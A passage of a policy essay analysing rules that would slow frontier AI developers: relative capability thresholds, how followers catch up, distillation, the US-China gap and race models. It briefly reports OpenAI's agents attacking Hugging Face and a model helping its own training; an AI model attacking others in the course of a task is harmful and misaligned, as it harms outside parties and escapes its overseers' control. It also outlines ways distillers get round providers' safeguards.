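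Embedded evaluators could give the regulator the scores of internal models. But if the regulator publishes a line six points below the top score, anyone can add six and learn how good the leader's secret model is. If it keeps the line confidential, followers cannot tell whether their next model will cross it. Arnold and Bernardo count how certainly a company can predict that a rule will affect it among the qualities of a good threshold. Rounding the published line to the nearest five points would protect the leader's secret a little, but would treat some developers near the edge unfairly.

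### Staying just below a moving line

A follower has a reason to stop just short of a relative line, as it does with a fixed spending or compute threshold. A relative line makes stopping more attractive, because the follower's product can improve whenever the leader's does, while a product kept below a fixed capability line falls further behind.

C could do this under the points line. At the first quarterly review its best model has 175 points, exactly on the line, but it releases one with 174. It then raises its public score by one point a quarter while its research continues to gain the normal three. A year later its public score is 178, a point below the line, but its best unreleased model has 187, two points more than A's best. C can take the lead by releasing that model.

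Even a company that hides nothing could avoid training any model above the line while it collects chips, data and untested methods for one very large run. The rule would slow that company for a while, but it would also set up a sudden jump in capability.

One remedy is a wider band in which developers must report but need not slow down. Any developer within, say, 12 points of the leader would have to admit evaluators, disclose its internal models' scores and give notice of large training runs. Evaluators would then have been inside C from the first review and would have seen the stronger models. Another remedy is a limit that tightens gradually as a company approaches the leader, so that crossing any particular point adds little to its restrictions.

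### Coverage that changes from quarter to quarter

The lead in AI changes hands often. Globaia, using Epoch AI's data, counts 12 times since March 2023 that the top index score passed from one company to another, or more than once every four months. In the example, the top-two line covers B for three quarters, frees it for one, covers it for another and then frees it again. A company cannot easily hire evaluators, sell 70 percent of its compute to customers and then reverse both three months later. Its investors and customers could not plan around such changes either.

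Measurement error causes some of the switching. For four leading models of 2024 and 2025, Epoch AI's 90 percent confidence intervals are between 2.8 and 5 points wide, or roughly two and a half to four months of frontier progress. Epoch scored Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at about 144.6 and OpenAI's o3 at about 147.1, but their intervals overlap. A six-month line could therefore put a company on the wrong side through noise alone. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues more broadly that nobody can measure the frontier.

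A drafter can reduce the switching by making it harder to leave the rule than to enter it. A company might come under the rule when it gets within six points of the leader, and leave only after it is more than ten points behind in two reviews in a row. This would keep B under the rule throughout the example, since it is never more than three points behind. But a company that has really fallen behind would still wait three to six months to be released. The regulator could also use a coarser measure, covering a company only when it is confident that the company's score is above the line, and accept that it will sometimes act a few months late.

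### A leader when nobody is dangerous

There is always a leader, so a purely relative rule always slows someone down. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index in March 2023 with 122 points, and Globaia puts the current top score at 174. A relative rule in 2023 would have slowed OpenAI because of a model that scored 52 points below today's best.

The opposite error, leaving out a dangerous model, is more serious. If the leader jumps 20 points ahead, the company in second place falls outside the line even though its model is no less dangerous than before. The rule also applies regardless of how careful a company is. One of Fist and colleagues' criteria for a good policy is that it avoids systematically disadvantaging more cautious developers. A relative line fails that criterion whenever the most careful developer is also the leader, because it slows that company down and lets a careless one seven points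 behind carry on.

The usual reply is to add an absolute floor, so that the rule covers a developer only if it is near the leader and its model is above a fixed level of dangerous capability. Arnold and Bernardo instead join their two conditions with "or", so the law could cover the most advanced models even if none of them were dangerous. Requiring both conditions prevents that, but it exempts a developer far behind the leader even if its model is dangerous.

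A rule could deal with both errors by having a floor, below which it would cover nobody, and a ceiling, above which it would cover everyone. Between the two, it would cover only developers close to the leader. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed something like the ceiling in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Under his proposal, developers would agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross them until researchers could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. Pachocki did not specify the first limit.

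With a floor of 175 and a ceiling of 183 in the example, the rule would still cover A and B at the start. If every score were 20 points lower, it would cover no company. Followers could use their freedom to close the gap until they reached 183, after which they would have to meet the same conditions as the leader. The regulator would still need good tests of dangerous capability to set the two levels, but between them the relative line would determine which companies had to slow down.

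## How quickly others would catch up

The time a follower needs to draw level depends on how far behind it is and how much faster than the leader it moves. Count the leader's normal progress in one month as a speed of 1. Let g be the gap in months of normal progress, f the follower's speed, and s the leader's speed under the slowdown. Then:

months to draw level = g / (f − s)

Suppose the gap is seven months and the rule holds the leader to half speed. A follower that the slowdown doesn't affect needs 7 / (1 − 0.5) = 14 months to catch up. A follower that learns from the leader will probably slow down too, because the leader is producing less for it to learn from. If it falls to three-quarters speed, it needs 7 / (0.75 − 0.5) = 28 months. If it falls to half speed, it never catches up.

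The catch-up time is very sensitive to the difference between the leader's and the follower's speeds. If the follower in the second case moves at 65 percent of normal speed instead of 75, it needs 47 months instead of 28. Catching up also takes much longer if the leader slows down less. The training cap that doubles every year left the leader with about 77 percent of its former speed, so an unaffected follower seven months behind would need about 30 months to catch up.

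### How far behind Chinese developers are

China has the strongest developers that a US rule could not bind, so most research on gaps measures how far Chinese models trail American ones. For each day since 2023, Epoch AI took the best Chinese model's score on its capabilities index and counted back to when the best US model last scored no higher, treating scores within a point of each other as equal. The gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, 14 months after OpenAI released it.

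Measured this way, the gap grows by a day every day until a stronger Chinese model appears. In December 2025, no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released that April, so the gap was about eight months.

Estimates from 2026 differ on whether Chinese models are catching up with US ones. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that leading Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Its estimate for most of 2025 was six to ten months. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the same DeepSeek model, put it about eight months behind and concluded that the gap was widening, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. The model nearly matched the best US models in mathematics, so the choice of tests may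 explain part of the disagreement.

Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser and an advocate of open models, is unusual in estimating how fast open and closed models are improving as well as the gap between them. It used METR's measurements of the longest task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports the results from September 2026, which put open models 4.4 months behind. Their task length doubled every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, open models are improving about 1.4 times as fast as closed ones and would catch up in about 11 months without any slowdown.

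That now looks unlikely. In Mozilla's September data, the best open model was three points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis's index. By late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on that index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in between, which explains some of the wider gap, but US companies had also released much stronger models.

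A gap in months can also shrink without the follower getting any closer in ability. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January, and by eight index points. At the 14 points a year that the frontier gained after reasoning models appeared, eight points would take almost seven months, so the frontier had most likely sped up.

All these estimates depend on release dates. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) separates a backward-looking gap from a forward-looking one. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader first had a model as good as the follower's current best. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to match the leader's current best model. The forward-looking gap is the better value for g in the formula, but nobody can observe it until the follower has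 matched that model. If a leader releases a much stronger model, the forward-looking gap may jump that day, while the backward-looking gap hardly changes.

The leader may also have had the model for months before releasing it. ChinaTalk adds two months to the US lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally first, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. With a gap of nine months instead of seven, the two followers in the opening example need 18 and 36 months to catch up.

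### What a follower gains by following

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, estimated how far Chinese companies would trail American ones if they could not learn from American models. The leading US companies have access to roughly 16 times as much compute as their Chinese rivals, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, IFP calculated that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. According to ChinaTalk's description of the method, IFP then used the limited experimental evidence on distillation, such as work with DeepSeek-R1, to estimate that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months.

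A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, so on IFP's figures each doubling of compute is worth a little over three months. Distillation is then worth two doublings, or four times as many chips, the comparison 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* makes. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft reaches a similar result, estimating that a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

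In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute a developer needs severalfold, but not tenfold. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size with about a sixth of the training data. Its developers also used other techniques, so distillation accounts for at most about a sixfold saving in data there.

A student model also has to be large enough to reproduce its teacher's abilities. DeepSeek-R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, scored 79.8 percent on a US mathematics competition. Its student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent, the one with 7 billion scored 55.5 percent and the one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent. Epoch AI adds that a developer probably still needs large-scale reinforcement learning of its own to get good reasoning across many kinds of task.

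ChinaTalk's December 2026 synthesis concludes that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind the US and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow it closely. ChinaTalk thinks this drafting is worth a bit more than 6.5 months in all, since it includes more than distillation.

The AI Futures Project puts the raw US lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted, because so much Chinese progress comes from American models and algorithms. With the leader halted (s = 0), closing that lead in a year implies that Chinese developers would move at between a third and two-thirds of their normal speed.

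Others may catch up in less than a year. Chinese developers usually match an American model's capabilities about seven months after its release. During a halt, they would still have the models already released, but not the newer ones that normally come out while they are catching up. The halt would therefore slow the last part of their progress most.

If half of a follower's progress depends on the leader's pace, the follower drops to three-quarters speed when the leader drops to half speed, as in the opening example. The table compares this follower with an unaffected one, both starting seven months behind the leader.

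| Leader's speed | Unaffected follower draws level after | Leader's lost progress by then | Half-dependent follower draws level after | Leader's lost progress by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halted | 7 months | 7 months | 14 months | 14 months |
| Half | 14 months | 7 months | 28 months | 14 months |
| Three-quarters | 28 months | 7 months | 56 months | 14 months |

A harsher slowdown uses up the lead sooner, but it delays the same amount of progress before the follower catches up. That amount is the initial lead divided by the share of the follower's progress that doesn't depend on the leader. This fits the AI Futures Project's view that a US slowdown without an international agreement can gain at most a year or so.

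Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that outputs from frontier models give a training run a very good start on reasoning, but thinks they are far from the main driver of Chinese progress. If that is right, the columns for the unaffected follower are closer to the truth. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, thinks the distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported had very mixed effects, though he thinks distillation can help a company catch up much faster in an area where it is weak.

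Neither view includes a number, and IFP's number rests on few experiments. The gap offers some support for IFP, because something besides compute must be helping a company that trails by only seven months with a sixteenth of the compute. Better methods could be part of the explanation.

### Cheaper methods, blocked copying and scarce chips

Chinese developers have invented important ways to save compute, including a more efficient form of attention, the mechanism a language model uses to relate words to one another. But Epoch AI sees no reason to expect companies with little compute to find such methods faster than companies with more. AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, so those with more compute can run more experiments. The best-paid researchers also tend to work for the richest companies, and American companies can copy what Chinese companies publish.

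Those arguments apply to a leader that is free to use its compute. A rule that limits experiments would reduce the leader's advantage in finding new methods, while Chinese researchers would keep working. Epoch AI also expects leaders to pull ahead in the next few years by running more copies of better models on their own research. A slowdown aimed at recursive self-improvement would restrict this, while followers could start doing it. According to CNAS (2026), a US security think tank, the Chinese company MiniMax already claims that its M2.7 model helped with its own training.

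Followers may lose some speed for reasons unrelated to a slowdown. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use automatic classifiers to spot attempts to harvest it. Early evidence at Anthropic suggests that this has cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. ChinaTalk reports that OpenAI's testers now recover hidden reasoning less than 1 percent of the time, down from 54 percent.

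Companies can get around the barriers to distillation. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some of them sell their customers' prompts and the model's answers as training data. Companies can also train a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, an answer and a short summary. Programming is the hardest area to protect, because a customer who uses Claude to write software can see each action it takes, and a distiller can check the resulting code by running tests. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges with Claude were aimed at software engineering and long tasks. ChinaTalk thinks Chinese companies have gained the most from American models in coding, which is also the skill that matters most for automating AI research.

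Chips may be a tighter constraint. 80,000 Hours expects about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power to come from American chips by the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally and smuggle others, but they get most of this compute by renting chips in data centres abroad, mainly in Malaysia and Singapore. Washington has since tightened the rules on such rentals, and Zhipu AI has reportedly delayed its releases because it has less access to advanced chips. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the gap could widen to nine months if the curbs on distillation slow Chinese developers further. But DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's chips. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, but is less sure about the longer run.

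Anthropic has argued for closing both routes. In its essay on AI leadership in 2028, it describes America's task as largely to avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Curbs on distillation would benefit Anthropic commercially, but they would also make a US slowdown safer for anyone worried about China, since every reduction in f lengthens the time before a Chinese developer catches up.

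### Slower research and later releases

Limiting inputs such as compute slows the leader's progress and so narrows the gap. ChinaTalk expects that under a moderate limit the US would lose part of its lead but stay ahead. By IFP's scaling, a leader that permanently halved its development compute would eventually lose about three months of its lead over a Chinese rival, and one that cut it by three-quarters would lose six and a half months.

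Stricter limits would use up more of the gap. The minimum shares that the AI Futures Project proposes would leave a company the equivalent of about a tenth of its compute for improving models. On the same scaling, a company that used to spend half its compute that way would lose about seven and a half months, which is more than the measured gap. But the follower could distill less as the gap closed, so it would not get the full benefit.

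The AI Futures Project gives another reason why slowing down might even increase the lead. US companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined government, so if they race to superhuman AI, Chinese spies might steal it soon afterwards. In a slowdown, spies would have only weaker models to steal, and companies could use the time to improve their security. The argument depends on companies doing so, which a rule on compute alone does not require.

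Delaying the release of finished models works differently, because the leader keeps improving its models at full speed and only waits longer to sell access to them. For that reason, ChinaTalk does not count release delays as pacing, although it thinks US regulation is heading in this direction. If drafting is worth about six months to Chinese companies and US companies hold their models back for six more months, the Chinese companies lose about six months of fresh models to learn from. ChinaTalk expects the true gap to hold steady or even widen.

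Public comparisons could show followers catching up even if they gain no ground on the leader's internal models. Suppose the leader normally releases a model two months after finishing it, and followers trail its public models by seven months and its internal models by nine. The leader then starts holding every model back for six extra months. A follower that learns nothing from the leader progresses at the same pace as before. One that owes half of its progress to the leader's released models falls three months further behind, which is half of the extra delay.

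| Months behind the leader's best internal model | Usual release | Six extra months |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's best public model | 2 | 8 |
| Follower that learns nothing from the leader | 9 | 9 |
| Follower that relies on the leader for half its progress | 9 | 12 |

Judging by public models, the half-dependent follower would seem to move from seven months behind to four, although it is really three months further behind the leader's best work. A regulator that relied on public scores might loosen a slowdown because China seemed to be catching up when it was falling further behind.

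A rule that makes companies wait before using new models for their own research can help others catch up faster. The AI Futures Project's nine-month limit encourages companies to sell models before using them for research. Distillers would then be able to learn from nearly the newest model while the leader's researchers worked with an old one.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic has postponed its next pretraining run, the clearest recent case of a leader choosing to train later. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its security and alignment work by the new start date. Tech Trenches notes that outsiders cannot check the original or new start date. However, Anthropic had already told investors in an October filing that it had delayed a new base model by more than a month.

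In December, forecasters led by Lifland used their model of AI progress to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5 to 7 percent of six weeks. If every six weeks brought another postponement of two to three days, an unaffected follower seven months behind would need almost ten years to catch up.

The effect is probably so small because postponing one run stops neither Anthropic's other research nor anyone else's training, so other companies can reach the same capabilities while Anthropic waits. Amodei called the delay "very substantial", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and for Anthropic's own position he may be right, since six weeks is a large part of a lead that lasts only a few months. A delay by one company can therefore set it back a good deal while hardly slowing the frontier, which is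 the main argument for binding all the leaders together.

### Followers in the same country

US companies usually trail the leading US company by much less than Chinese companies do. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei's November essay put the usual gap between US frontier companies at a few months at most, and their usual lead over Chinese models at six to 12 months at most. In late November, models from OpenAI, Google and Meta all ranked between Claude Fable 5.2 and the best Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index. The order depends on the test, and Google says that its Gemini 4 Neon, released on November 18, ranks first on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents.

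The leading companies were already close a year earlier. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each released a leading model within an 11-day span in November 2025, and the models scored 150, 154 and 150 on Epoch AI's index. At 14 points a year, the four-point gap equals about three and a half months of progress, and the margins of error overlap.

These rivals can also move quickly, because they have large amounts of compute and can hire one another's researchers. Tech Trenches reports that Amodei said in October 2026 that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". A company that delays a release may therefore keep its lead over Chinese companies that rely on distillation but lose its lead over American ones.

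If the rule held only the current leader to half speed, an unaffected US company three months behind would catch up in six months. But a slowdown rule usually covers everyone close to the leader. If it covers companies within m months of the leader, a domestic follower that starts g months behind stays free for only (g − m) / (f − s) months, where f is the follower's speed and s is the leader's. For example, with the leader at half speed and the line at four months, a company that starts ten months behind moves freely for (10 − 4) / (1 − 0.5) = 12 months before the rule starts to slow it too.

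At that point it still trails by four months of progress. Like C and D under the points line, it can catch up fully only if newly covered companies get a looser limit for a while. It cannot overtake the leader in either case, as long as the regulator knows about its best model. A company that starts three months behind is covered from the first day, so it never has a period of unrestricted progress.

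### When a foreign follower draws level

A Chinese follower would reach the same point and could keep going, because the US rule does not bind it. Whether it would pass the leader depends on how it caught up.

Distillation alone cannot take a follower past the company whose models it distills. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, gave this as a reason for banning his company's AI division from distilling other companies' models, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. If half of a follower's progress came from the leader, the follower would move at half speed once it caught up. If the rule also held the leader to half speed, the two would then stay level.

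IFP's figures suggest a less comfortable outcome. Based on compute alone, Chinese developers would trail by 13 months but still progress at full speed, provided their compute grew as fast as their rivals'. They would catch up with a half-speed leader after 13 / 0.5 = 26 months, close to the 28 months for a half-dependent follower, but they would then pull ahead, progressing twice as fast as the leader. The supply of chips therefore matters even more after the follower catches up than before.

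The AI Futures Project answers that the US can speed up again if Chinese dominance looks imminent. It would have to do so before the gap reaches zero, because new training runs take time, and Epoch AI uses three months as a plausible length for one. To keep three months of its seven-month lead, the US would have to lift a half-speed limit after 16 months instead of 28, even against a half-dependent follower. By then it would have lost eight months of progress instead of 14.

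## Whether letting others catch up is desirable

People who advise speeding up again before China catches up treat a shrinking lead as a loss. Some people in the 2026 debate would see it as a gain, at least when the companies catching up are smaller rivals of Anthropic and OpenAI. Few of them have proposed a rule that binds only the leaders, but their complaints about other plans amount to an argument for one.

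### The case for a smaller gap

AP's *The problem with slowing down AI* reports a warning from Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, that Amodei's plan could concentrate power further, because a few labs in one country would agree on standards and on how fast AI should advance. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Amodei's company is winning the race. Two American companies dominate progress at the frontier, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Slowing only those two would give others a chance to share the lead.

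A smaller gap also makes racing less rewarding. A company that expects a speed limit as soon as it pulls ahead has less to gain from cutting corners to get there. Similarly, in the model of rival states in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a mutual pause is stable under a wider range of conditions when the winner's advantage is smaller.

Fairness is another reason to spare followers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and a developer a year behind had nothing to do with it. Amodei wrote in September that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it, since similar but less severe ones had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. His argument extends responsibility to all the leaders but gives no reason to burden followers. Aditya Sinha, who writes on public policy in The New Indian Express, makes a similar argument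 about countries. He objects that the chip controls and curbs on distillation Amodei wants to use to slow China also slow countries in third place, such as India.

### What a lead pays for

The opposing view is that a lead gives a careful developer time for safety work. A company three months ahead can spend two months on testing and still release first. The idea goes back at least to *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which teams skimp on safety to finish first. Roussel and colleagues build on that model and expect that more players would leave less room for a pause. Trust is also harder to establish in a larger group, since two companies form one pair of rivals and five form ten.

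Amodei does not want the leaders to lose their position. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give them time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". In his November essay, he added that a leading company can do more to pull the others towards better safety practices, though he conceded that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. The newsletter writer thezvi, who supports much of the plan, replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company can set a safety example from second place. Amodei accepts this in a footnote but thinks the effect is weaker.

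In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out when a company that cares only about profit would give up its lead. In their model, two firms each choose how fast to improve, from not at all to a maximum speed. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research and institutions, rises at a fixed rate below that maximum. While the stronger firm's capability is above the threshold, there is some risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. Until a disaster happens, each firm earns more as it improves and less as its rival does.

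Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the first, both firms race forever. In the second, the follower races, the leader at some point slows down or stops to let it catch up, and the two then advance together at the pace of safety. A pattern is an equilibrium if neither firm could do better by changing its behaviour alone. When the risk of disaster is low, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing isn't. The reverse holds when the risk is high, and both are equilibria in between.

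One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples falls in this middle range, with the leader slightly ahead and its capability exactly at the safety threshold. If the leader races on, its expected profits are worth 0.345 times its current annual rate of profit. If it slows down and lets the follower catch up, they are worth 0.340 if the follower then keeps racing, and their formulas give about 0.370 if the follower then slows down too. Giving up the lead therefore lowers the leader's expected profits by 1.5 percent in the first case and raises them by 7 percent in the second.

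A law can commit in advance to binding followers once they catch up. Without that commitment, leaders have good reason to resist a rule that binds only them.

The model leaves out two of the objections to catching up, though. Its safety threshold rises at the same rate whoever is ahead, so a leader cannot use its spare time to raise the threshold faster. Risk in the model also depends only on the capability of the strongest AI model, so a careless developer in front is no more dangerous than a careful one.

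### The careless follower

Some evidence on carelessness comes from an experiment with people instead of companies. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 participants who raced in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe development and moved one step, or Unsafe development and moved one and a half. Unsafe choices earned more immediately but raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying the race. That risk could reach 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round.

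The researchers had predicted that players would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was higher, and that players' general attitudes to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, players who were behind tended to choose Unsafe more often, and players who were ahead less often. Players were also much more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. On average, winners had chosen Unsafe more often than losers, as one would expect when Unsafe moves are faster.

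This gives some support to the worry that a careless follower may reach a dangerous level first, but I don't think a legislator should put much weight on it.

The effect of a player's position was statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not in another, and a setback in the game hurt only the player who took the risk. The result also supports arguments both for and against letting others catch up. A rule that closes the gap gives followers less reason to take risks, but it also removes the comfortable lead that made the players in front more careful.

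### The charge that slowing down protects incumbents

Many critics think a slowdown would keep the current leaders in place rather than let others catch up. The American Conservative argues that regulation would burden young companies with costs that only rich ones can meet, and that a coordinated slowdown would let the leaders cut their enormous spending on training without fear that a more ambitious rival would overtake them. The magazine compares the plan to a Depression-era proposal by Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, for trade associations that would keep prices high. Swope's plan applied only to firms with at least 50 employees, which the magazine calls the "frontier" threshold of its time.

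Members of the Trump administration share the suspicion. Salon's *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance found it odd that so many frontier companies were begging the government to regulate them, and said the request might be a "Trojan Horse". Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said the companies were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* notes that he was giving his personal opinion.

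Sinha cites the economist George Stigler's argument that industries usually acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit. He also reports that a proposed self-regulatory body for AI failed in August after the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI called the President to object that it would entrench the top three labs. But he sees a problem with Stigler's theory, since the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March, and companies don't usually capture a regulator that is punishing them.

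The strength of the charge depends on which firms the rule covers. Exempting smaller firms, as the tiers in the FRONTIER Act largely do, removes most of the complaint about costs. Amodei has repeatedly said that regulation should spare smaller companies that are not at the frontier, according to Lawfare. An exemption also weakens the complaint about savings, because a leader can't safely cut its research budget while rivals outside the rule are racing to overtake it. Similarly, a cartel tends to lose customers to competitors that can produce as much as they like.

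The objection is stronger against a frontier definition that covers each firm once it catches up with the leaders. If all covered companies face the same speed limit, a newcomer can never pass the leader, so investors may hesitate to fund one. A looser limit for newly covered companies would address this, but it would allow faster progress near the frontier. Sinha makes a similar objection to safety gates, which he thinks freeze the companies' ranking on the day the government adopts them. That seems too strong if latecomers can copy the leaders' safeguards and get through the gates faster.

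A speed limit treats open-weight developers like any other company, but a safety gate may require a company to protect its model's weights from theft, which a company that publishes its weights cannot do. The American Conservative suggests that open models are the real target of regulation. It adds that Hugging Face used an open Chinese model, GLM, to decode the July attack because the safeguards on Anthropic's models blocked such work. A frontier line that exempts trailing open-weight developers would keep models like GLM available to defenders. But under such a gate, an open-weight developer that reached the frontier would have to stop publishing its best models or fail to pass.

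The critics also distrust the people who would do the measuring. METR takes no money from AI companies, but The American Conservative points out that some of its funding comes from an organisation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. If evaluators like these decided when a follower had caught up with the leaders, a rival could reasonably object. A government could address this objection by choosing and paying the evaluators itself, as it does with bank examiners.

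### The national lead

Letting domestic companies catch up is easier to support than letting Chinese companies do so, because even people who dislike concentration at home often want the United States to keep its lead over China. President Trump told reporters in Ireland on September 13 that the United States was ahead in AI and that he wanted to keep it that way, according to 凤凰网's *万斯称AI公司主动寻求监管像“特洛伊木马”，特朗普拒绝放缓AI发展* (2026). "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said. On social media he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that a slowdown would leave the country behind China.

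The Chinese response was hostile as well. Alberto sums it up as an accusation of a "Cold War playbook" and quotes the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, which accused Amodei of trying to hold back Chinese AI with technological barriers and exclude China from global governance. Trump rejected the plan because he thought it would give away the American lead, while the Global Times objected that it would preserve that lead. Amodei's essays give some grounds for both objections, since he calls for American companies to slow down and for tighter chip controls. Even so, he says the White House has since taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

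AP quotes Amodei as writing that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up "relatively little strategic advantage". He was describing a speed limit on recursive self-improvement that both sides would accept, which he compared to Cold War treaties that capped missiles. His claim is therefore weak support for a rule that binds only American companies.

Others defend one-sided precautions. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that safety advocates' concrete demands would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 percent, while America has a tenfold advantage in compute. In thezvi's view, the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and larger than Amodei says. Both arguments are convincing for tests, audits and evaluators. They are less convincing for a rule that holds the leaders to half speed, because, given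 the estimates of the gap, such a rule could erase the lead in 14 to 28 months.

Leaving American followers unrestricted does little to protect the national lead, because the rule slows them too once they get close to the leaders. A legislator who wants more competition at home and a constant lead over China needs a domestic frontier line to increase competition and another measure, such as chip controls or an agreement with Beijing, to keep the lead constant.

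### A race with four outcomes

Roussel and colleagues, philosophers at KU Leuven and elsewhere writing with co-authors from the Future of Life Institute, use a two-player model to show what a leader gives up when it slows down alone. Two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, are competing to reach superintelligence, and each either pauses or races. If the winner has raced, there is a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe that harms both, a figure the researchers base on surveys of AI experts. If the winner has paused, there is no catastrophe.

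Four parameters determine what the players do:

- The capability gap measures how far ahead the frontrunner is.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is measured against the benefit of a safe win, so at C = 2 a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, describes how unsure everyone is about what it takes to build superintelligence, and so how far luck can outweigh the gap.

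Combinations of these values produce four "worlds". In Safe Harmony, both states pause. In Preemption, both race. In Trust, both would rather pause together than race together, but each fears that the other will race, so either outcome can last. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses because it fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

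The formulas in the paper's appendix show where each world begins. The table uses W = 1 and σ = 0.1, one of the cases the researchers plot. Its first column gives the frontrunner's chance of winning if both states behave alike. This chance rises with the gap.

| Frontrunner's chance | Preemption | Subversion | Trust | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | C below 1.0 | C from 1.0 to 3.7 | Never | C above 3.7 |
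| 80% | C below 2.9 | C from 2.9 to 3.1 | Never | C above 3.1 |
| 50% (level) | C below 1.6 | Never | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | C above 8.9 |

A rule that binds only the leader corresponds to Subversion, in which the leader pauses while the laggard races. A leader that would win 90 percent of the time at equal effort wins about 67 percent of the time if it pauses alone, because the laggard gains speed by racing. But the risk of catastrophe falls from 15 percent to about 5 percent, since only a win by the laggard is dangerous.

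Suppose C is 2 and the laggard gradually catches up. The frontrunner still prefers to pause when its chance of winning is 90 percent, but at 80 percent both developers would rather race. Once they are level, a joint pause and a joint race are both stable. So the frontrunner stops being willing to pause before an agreement with its rival becomes possible. If a law made it slow down anyway, pressure to repeal the law would probably be greatest between those two points. A law that also bound the laggard once it caught up could hold both to the joint pause, but no American law can bind a Chinese developer.

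Sinha calls Amodei's essay a "Subversion document" because it assumes that China will keep racing and proposes export controls to hold it back. He argues that Subversion ends when the laggard comes to fear a catastrophe more, and that cutting its chip supply won't end it. The formulas support this, but cutting the supply could still reduce the risk. If it raised the frontrunner's chance from 90 to 95 percent, the laggard would still race, but the risk of catastrophe would fall from 5 percent to about 3. Sinha also notes that Trump's remark about winning puts W at its maximum. If W were 0.7 instead, and the frontrunner's chance were 90 percent, the laggard would join a pause at a C of about 2.3 rather than 3.7.

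The model has no stage at which a state merely slows down. It also treats the race as a single decision, so it cannot follow a gap that changes over time, and the rows of its table are snapshots. The paper lists both simplifications among its limitations.

### Why the leaders cannot simply agree

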